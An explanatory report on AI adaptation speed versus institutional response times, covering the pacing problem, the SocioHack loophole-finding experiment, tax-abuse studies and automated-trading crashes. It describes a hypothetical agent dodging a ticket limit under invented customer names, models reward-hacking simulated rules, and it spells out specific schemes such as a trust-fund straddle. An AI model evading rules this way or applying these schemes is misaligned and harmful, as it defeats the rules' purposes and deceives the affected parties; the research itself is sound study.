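# Whether AI systems can adapt to new rules and technical changes faster than human institutions

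## What is being compared

The comparison is between how fast deployed AI systems and human institutions can adapt to new rules and technical changes. A deployed system is an AI model in use, together with the software, tools and instructions around it. The institutions are legislatures, regulatory agencies, courts, and the bodies that set rules inside markets and companies. The question belongs to AI governance, the field concerned with how laws, regulators and companies control AI. Most of the interest in it comes from an argument about catastrophe. Software changes in hours or days, and law changes in months or years, so AI systems, or the firms that run them, might stay ahead of every control placed on them.

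Versions of this worry are now common in politics. Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who worked on technology policy under former prime minister Keir Starmer, told reporters that governments think in "years, not weeks or months", according to The Indian Express. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the most capable AI models (frontier models), wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that it believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, goes further in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks progress may speed up sharply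 within a year or two, and that developers should probably slow down now, until the security and governance needed to slow down later are in place.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems change fast. When a rule or a technical barrier changes, a system or the party running it can alter its behaviour within hours or days.
2. Institutions change slowly. Laws, regulators and courts need months or years to answer.
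3. Serious harm can happen in between.
4. Some of that harm is permanent, so a remedy that arrives late does not repair it.

The conclusion is that an AI system, or a firm using one, could cause a catastrophe before any institution stopped it, and could keep its lead no matter how often legislators rewrote the rules.

Premises 1 and 2 alone imply only a lag, and lags are ordinary. Tax law, for example, trails tax planning year after year, and nobody expects a catastrophe from it. Premise 3 makes this lag dangerous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on what would follow if AI systems sped up the building of better AI systems, gives one reason to believe premise 3: a sudden jump in capability leaves less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by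 more than 100 experts, discusses an example of premise 4, open-weight models. Developers publish these models' trained parameters for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

### Four ways an AI system adapts

Adaptation time is the time a system, or the party running it, needs to change its behaviour after a rule or a technical barrier changes. It can be a few seconds or more than a year, depending on what has to change and who has to change it. An invented case helps here. A firm that resells concert tickets runs an agent, meaning an AI model that takes many steps with software tools towards a goal, with little human direction. One morning a ticket site introduces a limit of four tickets per customer. (The times below are orders of magnitude, not measurements.)

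The quickest adaptation happens within one task. The agent orders ten tickets, receives a refusal, and places three smaller orders under three customer names. The model's outputs change because the refusal is now part of the text it works from, while its parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same. This takes seconds to hours, and the model does it without any employee of the firm needing to know. The change is usually lost when the task ends, unless some software keeps a record for the next one. The agent here has used a loophole, a way to comply with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Whether real models find new loopholes when someone closes the old ones has to be tested by experiment. The scope for adapting within a task has grown, however. Bengio and colleagues describe large gains from letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it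 answers.

An AI system can also adapt through changes to its instructions or software. An employee of the reseller can edit the standing instructions that the agent receives with every job, or connect it to a new tool, such as a service that supplies fresh customer accounts. This work takes the human operators minutes or days, and it changes the deployed system without changing the model. If the firm lets the agent edit its own instructions or code, the model can do part of this work too.

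Retraining changes the model's parameters. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's outputs and the training procedure adjusts the model to score higher. A small adjustment may take days, while a new version of a frontier model takes weeks or months, including the testing before release. The developer's staff choose what to reward, pay for the chips and set the timetable, so the model is not adapting itself. The staff can also delay the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that the company was delaying the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The ticket reseller probably cannot retrain its model, because it rents the model and has to wait for the developer.

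The slowest route is to reorganise the firm that uses the system. The reseller could set up a dozen subsidiaries, each with its own allowance of tickets, or move its business to a country without a limit. Bengio and colleagues list such relocation, which economists call regulatory arbitrage, among the obstacles to governing AI across borders. It takes months to years, because people must sign contracts, hire staff and register companies. Managers and lawyers do the adapting, though a model may draft the paperwork. (One scenario, the Production Web, supposes that AI takes over this work too.)

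The statement that "AI adapts in hours" can be true of an agent's next order but false of both the model behind the agent and the company that profits.

### Adaptation in the world

Suppose a software company publishes a new version of its accounting program on Monday that closes a security flaw. The company has finished adapting, but on Tuesday none of its customers have installed the update, so an intruder can still use the flaw against them.

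Adaptation in the world is this kind of change outside the system, in installed software, factories, contracts, habits, staff and law. It should be timed separately because it can delay both AI systems and institutions. Even a remarkably skilled new model has little effect until people put it to use, and a regulator's remedy protects nobody until people carry it out. The pace also varies widely by place. Bengio and colleagues put the share of people who use AI at over half in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, when leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users.

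### The four parts of response time

Response time is the time from the start of a problem until an institution's remedy works. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses a related term, "governance latency", for the delay between the emergence of a problem and the capacity of institutions to respond effectively. Response time continues past that point until the remedy has taken hold. It has four parts: detecting, deciding, acting and taking hold.

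In the ticket example, with invented numbers, the reseller's agent begins to split its orders on day 0. Detecting this takes 30 days, because fans complain to different websites and an official at the consumer authority doesn't see the pattern until day 30. Deciding takes another 60 days, while the authority's lawyers work out whether the existing rule covers the practice, hear from the ticket sites, and settle on an order that will make the sites check identities. Acting, the step that would make the news, takes 10 days, in which the authority drafts, signs and publishes the order. The sites then need 50 days to build the identity check and switch it on, and the remedy takes effect only when they have done so. The total response time is 150 days.

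The parts lengthen for different reasons, so fixing a delay in one does little to shorten the others. In this example, a bigger legal department would not have shortened the first 30 days or the last 50.

Developments in AI are hard to detect partly because companies hold the evidence. Inc. Russia, describing the AI Security Institute's letter, reports that developers increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments and outside researchers risk learning late what the models can do. A duty to report is one remedy that addresses only detection. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that a planned British law would require essential services and others within its scope to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

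When deciding what to do, an institution faces what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects comes in slowly. A government that acts early may impose a measure that is ineffective or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed in the meantime. An institution can also decide before the problem starts by adopting a pre-set response, a remedy that takes effect when a stated condition occurs. For example, an exchange can set a rule that halts trading after a steep fall in prices.

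The last stage, when a decision takes effect, is easy to overlook because the decision is already public and looks finished. Bengio and colleagues observe that fixing a deployed AI model disrupts the operations that depend on it, and that the measures now available after deployment have limited effect. With an open-weight model, this last stage may never end, because copies of the old version remain in use.

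How long a response may safely take is a separate matter, which depends on how fast the harm grows.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim, older than the current concern with AI, that law and regulation change more slowly than the technology they govern. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

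His 2011 chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, makes a stronger claim than the definition needs. It argues that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock, regulation "ossified" and court proceedings notoriously slow. As a result, some problems are governed by obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

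Part of the problem is how legislators write rules. In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), Andrew Askland remarks that regulations on information technology often address the technology as it was at one moment, when it is already changing. He takes an example from Marchant about air quality. The US Congress tied the requirements for meeting an ozone standard to the standard itself and made no allowance for a change in it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically to reflect new science.

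Institutions could respond to the pacing problem by acting sooner, but early in a technology's life nobody knows what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and change is difficult. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) discusses this trade-off, called the Collingridge dilemma, alongside the pacing problem.

The pacing problem is also a claim about relative speed, so showing that institutions have become faster isn't enough to refute it. A regulator that halves its response time may still fall further behind the technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which expressly declines to predict that outcome, says that institutions may improve while still falling behind what changing technology demands of them.

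The standard statement for AI is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change while a policy is still being made. As an example, they point to current rules that use a computing threshold, which sets some developers' duties by the amount of computation used to train their models. Developers have since learned to raise performance by using more computation when the model is run, which a threshold based only on training doesn't include.

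*Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that, according to a United Nations scientific panel, the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that rate held for the two years a bill might take to go from first draft to entry into force, AI systems would by then be able to handle tasks roughly 11 to 64 times as complex as when drafting began. That range is wide, and any flaw in the measure of complexity would also affect it.

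These rates measure progress from one model to the next, not adaptation time. The ticket reseller can get round a new rule within the hour using a model that has not improved in a year. A much better model may do nothing to evade a rule if its operators do not want it to.

### Which case tests which premise

This report applies the premises to eight cases, of which seven are documented and one is a hypothetical scenario. In the first row, a patch is a change that fixes a flaw in software or closes a loophole in a rule.

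| Case | Premise | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Models that find new loopholes after a patch | 1 | Whether models themselves adapt when a rule changes |
| Automated trading and trading halts | 2 and 3 | Whether an institution can answer harm that arrives within minutes |
| Software flaws found by AI | 3 | How long people stay exposed between discovery and an installed repair |
| The attack on the AI company Hugging Face and other incidents of 2026 | 1 and 3 | How far agents get before people detect and stop them |
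| Controls on chip exports | 1 | How fast firms redesign products around a rule |
| A law that took years and orders that took days | 2 | How much institutions differ in speed |
| Attempts to speed up rule-making | 2 | Whether the slowness is a choice or a fixture |
| Companies run by AI (the scenario) | 1 to 4 | What would have to be true for the harm to become permanent |

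## Models that find new loopholes when rules are patched

Before today's models existed, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) predicted in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* that AI systems would find weaknesses in tax codes, financial rules and other social systems, and exploit them faster than institutions could recover. He wrote that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, cannot deal with dozens of newly discovered loopholes, let alone thousands.

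Reward hacking occurs when an AI system reaches the goal its designers set by a route they never intended. In one football simulation, a program found that if it kicked the ball out of play, the goalkeeper had to throw it back in, leaving the goal undefended. The designers had not thought to rule this out. Legislators face much the same problem, because nobody can write down every exception and condition in advance.

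Schneier said this kind of search works only if someone expresses the rules in a form a computer can process, gives the system a goal, and supplies feedback on how well each attempt did. Chess meets all three conditions, but most of social life is too ambiguous to meet them, and he counted that ambiguity as a defence for the near term. Tax and finance worried him more because their rules are already close to algorithms that calculate a liability from a set of figures.

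Schneier expected defenders to gain more in the long run, since legislators could search a draft for loopholes and close them before the law took effect. The dangerous period comes earlier, while old laws that nobody has searched for loopholes remain in force. He returned to the argument in May 2026 in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, writing that software vendors can patch their products in days, while a country generally takes years to amend its tax code, with lobbyists pressing legislators to leave the loophole alone. He was also confident that the major investment banks were already secretly using AI to analyze tax codes, though he offered no evidence.

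His example of a loophole that survives is carried interest, a US provision under which investment managers pay the lower capital gains rate on much of their income. Various administrations have tried to close it. People already know about this loophole without AI's help, and a faster legislative procedure wouldn't close it because too few legislators would vote to do so.

### How SocioHack works

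Schneier's 2021 examples came mostly from games and simulated robots. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on rules that resemble real ones. Its benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems. In each, a language model is trained by reinforcement learning while the rules change in response to what it does.

Thirty-two of the systems are historical. For each one, the researchers took a real set of rules that was later amended to close loopholes, removed those amendments, and kept them as an answer key. The rules include the US regulation on share trading by company insiders, the salary cap in American professional basketball and the conditions on airline tickets. Another 20 systems are synthetic. A commercial model wrote them around known types of loophole, such as a threshold that people can stay just below, and human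 annotators refined them. The last 20 are fictional. They have exactly the same structure as the synthetic systems but are set in places such as a magical academy or an interstellar alliance, so that knowledge of real institutions helps little.

The model being trained was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model much smaller than frontier models. In each round it received a description of the rules and its role, a list of what earned and lost points, and every patch so far. Its task was to score highly, and the prompt did not mention loopholes. The model then wrote a plan in ordinary prose. It never saw the list of actions that the simulator recognised or the formulas that turned actions into consequences.

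A different model, Gemini 3 Flash, runs the simulation. It picks out the actions in the plan that appear on the hidden list, works out their consequences from rules that the researchers fixed beforehand, and adds up the points. The reward for a plan is then

R = η + q.

The term η is 0 if the plan breaks a patch or makes no sense, which makes the whole reward 0. It is 0.5 if the plan complies but doesn't beat the best score so far, and 1 if it does both. The term q, between 0 and 1, reflects how the plan's score ranks among the six plans in that round. A compliant plan therefore earns between 0.5 and 1.5 if it sets no record, and between 1 and 2 if it does. The training procedure subtracts the average reward of the six plans from each plan's reward and adjusts the model towards the plans that did better than average.

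This formula favours plans that follow the literal wording of every patch and still raise the score. Openly breaking the rules earns no reward, so training does little to encourage it.

After each round, Gemini writes a patch for every loophole that a plan successfully exploited, and the patches go into the next round's prompt. A standard run has ten rounds and 60 plans.

### A drug-patent law and its patches

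One of the historical systems models the Hatch–Waxman Act, the US law on generic drugs. When a brand-name drug maker sues a generic competitor over a patent, the regulator must delay approving the competitor's product for up to 30 months. Under the original law, a company could obtain several of these delays in a row by suing over further patents.

The first loophole the training run produced was repeated stays, and the first patch limited each company to one stay. The US Congress made the same change in 2003. The next patches capped the delay and the payment in settlements where the brand-name company pays the generic maker to keep its product off the market for a while. In reality, the Supreme Court addressed this practice in 2013, in *FTC v. Actavis*, when it held that such payments can be challenged under antitrust law.

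The loopholes found next in the run were smaller. A company can extend its protection by reformulating the drug or using a different salt of the compound. It can also file many lawsuits over one drug, or "product-hop", moving patients to a slightly altered version before generic competition arrives. Later patches capped the total period of exclusivity, limited the number of lawsuits per drug and restricted product-hopping. Bills before Congress would do some of this, but none had become law when Liu and colleagues wrote in 2026.

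The run followed the order of the real reforms, the first two of which were ten years apart, and then went beyond them. The researchers call the match in order a tendency, not a guarantee. The model's training data could also explain the result without foresight. Lawyers and journalists have written about repeated stays, *Actavis* and product-hopping for years, and the training data probably includes some of that writing. Even the unenacted reforms appear in published bills.

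### How much the model found

Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of known loopholes that the model's strategies matched, and precision, the share of its strategies that matched any known loophole. They allowed three other methods the same number of plans. Repeated sampling draws all the plans from the untrained model at once, with no feedback from patches. Repeated prompting shows the model each new patch but never changes its parameters. Evolutionary search has the model combine and vary its best plans.

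| Method | Recall, historical (%) | Precision, historical (%) | Recall, synthetic (%) | Recall, fictional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 78.73 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Training | 61.25 | 90.85 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

The main result is the 61.25% in the bottom row. Repeated sampling from the untrained model reached 53.75%, 7.5 points lower, so that model could already produce more than half of the historical loopholes given enough attempts.

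Much of the trained model's recall also came from its first successful strategy in each system, which matched 44.37% of the known patches on average. A single plan can match many patches because it can combine many tricks. For the airline system, which rewards cheap travel, one plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key. The plan used hidden-city tickets, where the traveller books a cheaper connecting flight through the city he wants and leaves the airport there. He would take only hand luggage, since checked bags go on to the final destination, and keep his frequent-flyer account off the booking because the airline might notice the pattern. Broad plans like this do well on recall, and the researchers acknowledge that the judging model may give them too much credit.

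Training and repeated prompting both showed the model every new patch, but repeated prompting found fewer historical loopholes than sampling that ignored the patches. In this experiment, then, adapting within the task worked badly, but retraining worked. The retraining took only ten updates to a comparatively small set of added parameters. After the same training, four other open-weight models, one with only 4 billion parameters, recovered between 46.25% and 51.88% of the historical loopholes.

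After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 12.8% of the trained model's strategies in the historical systems and about a third in the invented ones matched nothing in the answer key. These could be new loopholes or plans that wouldn't work. Another AI model rated their feasibility, but no lawyer tried them.

### How the patches and safeguards fared

To test whether patching eventually stops new loopholes from appearing, Liu and colleagues extended five of the historical runs to 100 rounds. The drug-patent run ended with 64 distinct loopholes and 58 patches, and the airline run with 65 loopholes and 54 patches. New loopholes were still appearing near the end. The researchers' explanation is that many patches prohibited the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, so a later plan could repeat the old idea in language that satisfied the patch.

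The results of the same runs are better for regulators than the paper's summary suggests. The most profitable plan came in round 12 in the drug-patent system and almost at once in the credit-card system. Later loopholes earned less. By the last round, the pass rate, apparently the share of plans that still got past the checks, was 17% for airline tickets and zero in the other four systems. A regulator who cared more about damage than about the number of loopholes might be fairly content with that. But a rule with 58 patches may also block honest business, and a regulator couldn't tell from a pass rate of zero whether it does.

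The safeguards inside the models did little. A model often refused when the researchers asked it outright to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never when they asked for a high score, even though its plans repeatedly exploited loopholes. When asked to review the strategies its own training had produced, the model flagged only 37% as exploitative. Multiplying the scoring penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. The researchers also tried several adjustments to the training on three high-stakes systems. The most effective setting lowered recall from 0.70 to 0.57, but did so by making the model's plans less varied.

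All of these defences are inside a model. Liu and colleagues did not test the defences an institution would use, such as human experts searching a draft rule for loopholes, formal checking of its logic, or monitoring once the rule takes effect.

### What the experiment implies about speed

SocioHack's regulator responds almost instantly. It detects every successful exploit, chooses a remedy and writes it into the rules before the next round. The remedy takes effect immediately because every later plan must comply. No legislature could act nearly this fast, yet loopholes kept appearing. If a patch forbids only the most recent exploit, patching faster just makes another one appear sooner.

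This complicates both the case for catastrophe and the usual answer to it. Rewriting the law at the speed of software would not be enough, because a legislature that patches loopholes after the fact is always one round behind. How much this matters depends on how much harm people can do while a loophole is open. In these runs the gains shrank as the patches accumulated, so patching quickly helped somewhat.

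The reliability of these results depends first on the simulator, because one AI model, Gemini, judged the plans of another. Human annotators accepted Gemini's reading of a plan in 89.8% of their judgments. In a separate test, the planning model guessed which of two plans would score higher and was right 53.7% of the time, close to chance, so it had probably not just learned which plans the simulator scored highly. These checks concern whether Gemini read the plans correctly, not whether a real airline, judge or rival company would have reacted as the simulation assumed. Liu and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence for a mechanism and not as a measure of economic damage.

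It is harder to rule out that the models remembered the historical loopholes, which came from news reports, forums and policy documents, the sort of text that language models train on. In the fictional systems, which contain no real names, the untrained model still found 60.6% of the planted loopholes. It can evidently recognise a weakness without recalling a particular law, although the types of weakness are textbook ones. Training beat plain sampling most clearly on the synthetic and historical rules, which keep realistic institutional language, but did 8.5 points worse than sampling in the fictional systems.

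Liu and colleagues attribute this to the design of the invented systems, which centre on one planted weakness and leave little to discover once it is found. But in their tests, a model trained only on the historical systems scored more than 15 points higher on the invented systems than models trained directly on them. That suggests the training taught something general about finding loopholes, though the figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, which inflates it.

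On balance, the experiment is good evidence that small models can write plausible workarounds for a rule, and that patching these one at a time doesn't stop the models from producing more. It is weaker evidence that training a model while its workarounds are being patched is much better than asking an untrained model 60 times.

### Tests on legal texts

SocioHack was designed to meet all of Schneier's conditions, including feedback after every attempt, which real law rarely provides. A taxpayer may wait years for an audit, and many are never audited. In two studies from 2025, models given legal texts but no score to optimize did much worse.

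Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, looked for a rarer and more disruptive type of flaw. They borrowed the term "zero-day" from software, where it means a flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about. They define a legal zero-day as a new discovery about how existing law works. The discovery must take effect without a lawsuit, come from outside the legal system, seriously disrupt government or society, and take weeks or months to fix.

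Their main example is Australia's constitution, which has barred dual citizens from sitting in the federal parliament since 1901. In 2017 several members were found to be dual citizens, some through foreign laws on descent that they had never thought about. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government's majority was threatened, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. All of this happened because people worked out what the existing law required, without any change to the law itself.

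Unlike a tax loophole, a flaw like this would matter to AI governance because it would slow the institution down rather than help an AI system adapt faster. It could, for example, put a regulator's appointments or powers in doubt just when the regulator needed to act. Sadler and Sherburn mention a 2013 case in New Zealand, where officials discovered that they had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated numerous appointments.

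To test models for this ability, volunteer lawyers made puzzles from existing legislation by changing a small but essential clause, such as a definition, so that the text still read naturally but the law no longer worked as intended. In one puzzle, narrower definitions excluded conduct that most people would assume to be illegal. Each model received the original and altered acts and had to explain what would go wrong.

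The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 10% of the puzzles, with a margin of error of 13.5 points either way. The lowest score was 1.85%, and none of the six results is clearly distinguishable from zero. The lawyers had also shortened the acts, which probably made the flaws easier to find than in real statutes. But each puzzle had only one correct answer, whereas someone searching a whole legal system can use any flaw they find.

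Results in tax law were more mixed. For *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme reconstructed 36 known US tax-avoidance strategies, mostly from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. Reconstructing each one took an expert at least nine hours, because the public descriptions leave out the details. The researchers then gave two models the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. A tax lawyer graded the answers. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 of 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 7.

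One of the 11 appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, in which several parties pool their investments, and a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains whatever the other loses. In an invented example, the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund. The fund sells the losing bet for a loss of $100, and the taxpayer reports $90 of it. The other parties then add money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning bet for a gain of $100, and the taxpayer reports only $10 of it. He can deduct a net $80, though the two bets together lost nothing. Congress had restricted straddles, but selling both halves within one tax year avoids the restrictions. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents for an earlier example and found none.

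This is some evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. The overall failure rate is also evidence of this, since a model that had memorised the 36 strategies could have repeated them.

The models were much worse at telling good schemes from bad. The researchers altered one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that it would certainly fail. Anthropic's newer Claude 4 still classified 20 of them as at least viable, and OpenAI's o3 classified 12 that way. Users therefore get many proposals, most of them faulty, and still need a tax lawyer to review them, at a rate that may exceed $1,000 an hour. Schneier also expected lawyers and accountants to verify what the AI proposes. A firm's adaptation time includes this review as well as the minutes the AI takes to generate a proposal.

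The models in both studies date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. In SocioHack, a year later, a small model did far better, but on an easier task with feedback. Other work in 2026 has applied models to statutes in bulk. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to examine 20 much-debated Greek laws. The model flagged 312 ambiguities and possible loopholes, most often vague terms such as "reasonable timeframe". Flagging a vague term falls well short of devising a working scheme to exploit it, and some lawyers would say that the vague terms are there for a reason.

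### How law deals with loopholes

The patches in SocioHack show the weakness of rules. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what people may not do, so anyone can read it and look for ways around it. Chip designers have redesigned products to fall just below export thresholds. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, instead states a purpose and leaves a judge to decide later whether someone's conduct defeated it.

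In the drug-patent case, a standard might forbid any step whose only real purpose is to delay a generic competitor. Repeated stays, payments to rivals and trivial reformulations would all be at risk from the beginning, without a new patch for each. The Supreme Court did something similar in *Actavis*, where it applied the existing broad prohibitions of antitrust law to payments that no federal statute specifically bans. Relying on a standard can avoid the wait for a new law, but winning a case still takes time. The *Actavis* decision came in 2013, after companies had been using such settlements for years.

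Tax systems have similar standards, though they are called general anti-avoidance rules. They allow a court or tax authority to disregard a transaction that people arranged mainly to avoid tax, and to tax them as if they had done the ordinary thing. The straddle scheme would be an obvious target, because the other parties seem to have had no reason except the tax result to increase their share of the fund between the two sales. But an auditor might never examine it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues point out that many avoidance schemes have just enough legal basis to escape penalties but would fail in court, and that the people who use them hope no auditor will look.

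SocioHack doesn't show how a standard would have performed, because its simulated regulator answered each exploit with another specific patch and had no judge to consult about a rule's purpose. This is the biggest difference between the experiment and real law. Adding a human or simulated judge who could strike down plans that defeat a rule's purpose would teach us more about legal systems than running another hundred rounds of patching.

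Standards have drawbacks too. People acting in good faith can't be sure in advance whether they are complying, so legislators tend to write rules for common conduct and keep standards for unusual cases. AI could upset this division of labour by helping many more firms devise clever schemes. Judges can consider ten schemes a year on their merits, but if ten thousand firms each devise one with a respectable legal argument, the courts will fall behind, and the firms will carry on with their schemes while they wait for a ruling.

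The other reply is to look for the loopholes first. Liu and colleagues suggest that a government could run this kind of training on a draft law and have experts check the results. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a small prototype for tax. They translated selected corporate and tax laws from several jurisdictions into computer code, and had a search program assemble thousands of possible structures for a multinational company that licenses a patent to its subsidiaries. They then compared only structures that did the same business in the same countries, which should all earn about the same after tax if the law is well designed. Some earned far more, and the best of them relied on two provisions of Dutch law that are part of the "Dutch sandwich", a notorious scheme for moving profits to tax havens such as Bermuda. The program found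 the scheme without being given a description of it, but people first had to choose the laws and put them into code.

A search like this can go wrong if drafters treat every flagged phrase as a fault. For example, replacing "reasonable timeframe" with "30 days" removes an ambiguity but also allows everyone to wait until day 30.

It is unclear whether governments or evaders would gain more from the same tools. Governments have some advantages that no company can match. They decide which arguments win in court. They can require a licence for an activity, which prohibits anything not explicitly permitted and leaves less room for creative compliance. A rich state can outspend most private parties on legal analysis and could reserve the best models for itself. It can also use AI to help write regulations and, because it chooses when to publish them, spend months privately searching a draft for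 loopholes.

Companies can adopt a new model without a procurement process or public consultation. They can read a new law the day it is published, while the regulator sees little of what they do. They may need only one successful loophole, and the profits can pay for the next round of legal argument. They can also search a large body of old law for loopholes. Parts of it have held up mainly because getting around them required expensive lawyers, and that protection weakens as legal advice becomes cheaper.

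The government's advantages are greatest for a new law with a narrow subject, such as a licensing system for developers of frontier models. Its drafters could spend six months searching the text for loopholes before anyone else saw it. The government could not do this for US tax law, which runs to hundreds of thousands of pages, according to Blair-Stanek and colleagues, and is already available to people who want to avoid tax.

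## Automated trading and the halts that stop it

Unlike a government drafting a licensing law, a stock exchange can't set its own timetable, because trading software may do its damage in minutes, before any official understands what is happening. US exchanges have dealt with this problem for decades, mainly through pre-set responses, so their record is a good test of whether slow institutions can govern fast software.

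The oldest of these responses predates most automated trading. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%, and the next year the industry adopted a rule that halts all share trading when the whole market drops steeply. Before 2020 the rule took effect only once, in October 1997, according to *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*, a post by the US stock exchange IEX. It did not take effect on 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

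### The crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with prices already falling that day, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, so its price follows the market as a whole. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

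Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and resells within seconds and rarely holds much for long. Around 2:41 they began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. The sell program counted this trading as extra volume and sold faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes to the end of 2:44. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, when hardly anyone else was buying, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

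The futures exchange, CME, then stopped trading automatically. According to US Senate testimony by its chairman at the time, Terrence Duffy (2010), the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts, and the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, usually 0.25 points, briefly reached 6.5. This set off a check in the exchange's software, which paused trading for five seconds from 2:45:28. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the sell program kept running until about 2:51.

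Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms' software stopped automatically after large price moves so that staff could check what was wrong, which removed buyers just when sellers needed them. Some of the remaining offers to buy were one-cent placeholders that the firms never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled these extreme trades.

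### Why five seconds could be enough

The selling led to more selling. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can trigger the next. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that the exchange's check existed to prevent this chain reaction. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. Buyers could therefore place orders without the price moving against them, and no new sales could trigger others.

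Five seconds is also a long time for software, ten times as long as the half-second fall that preceded the pause. It was barely enough time for a person to read a headline, but there was little news to read, because the companies in the index were worth about as much at 2:45 as at 2:30. A pause this short would do much less against a fall caused by bad news.

One crash can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. The E-mini hit its lowest price of the day at the moment of the pause, but the pause was designed to follow an extreme fall, and prices may have rebounded somewhat anyway. The pause also covered only the futures exchange, and the strangest trades in individual shares came afterwards.

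### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US trading in listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a fault in its own software that lasted about 45 minutes. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a server that was missed when Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers that sent out orders, and nobody checked his work. The eighth still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg.

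Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold the full amount, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered this stop and had not retested the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the Power Peg error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and the people who received them generally didn't read them.

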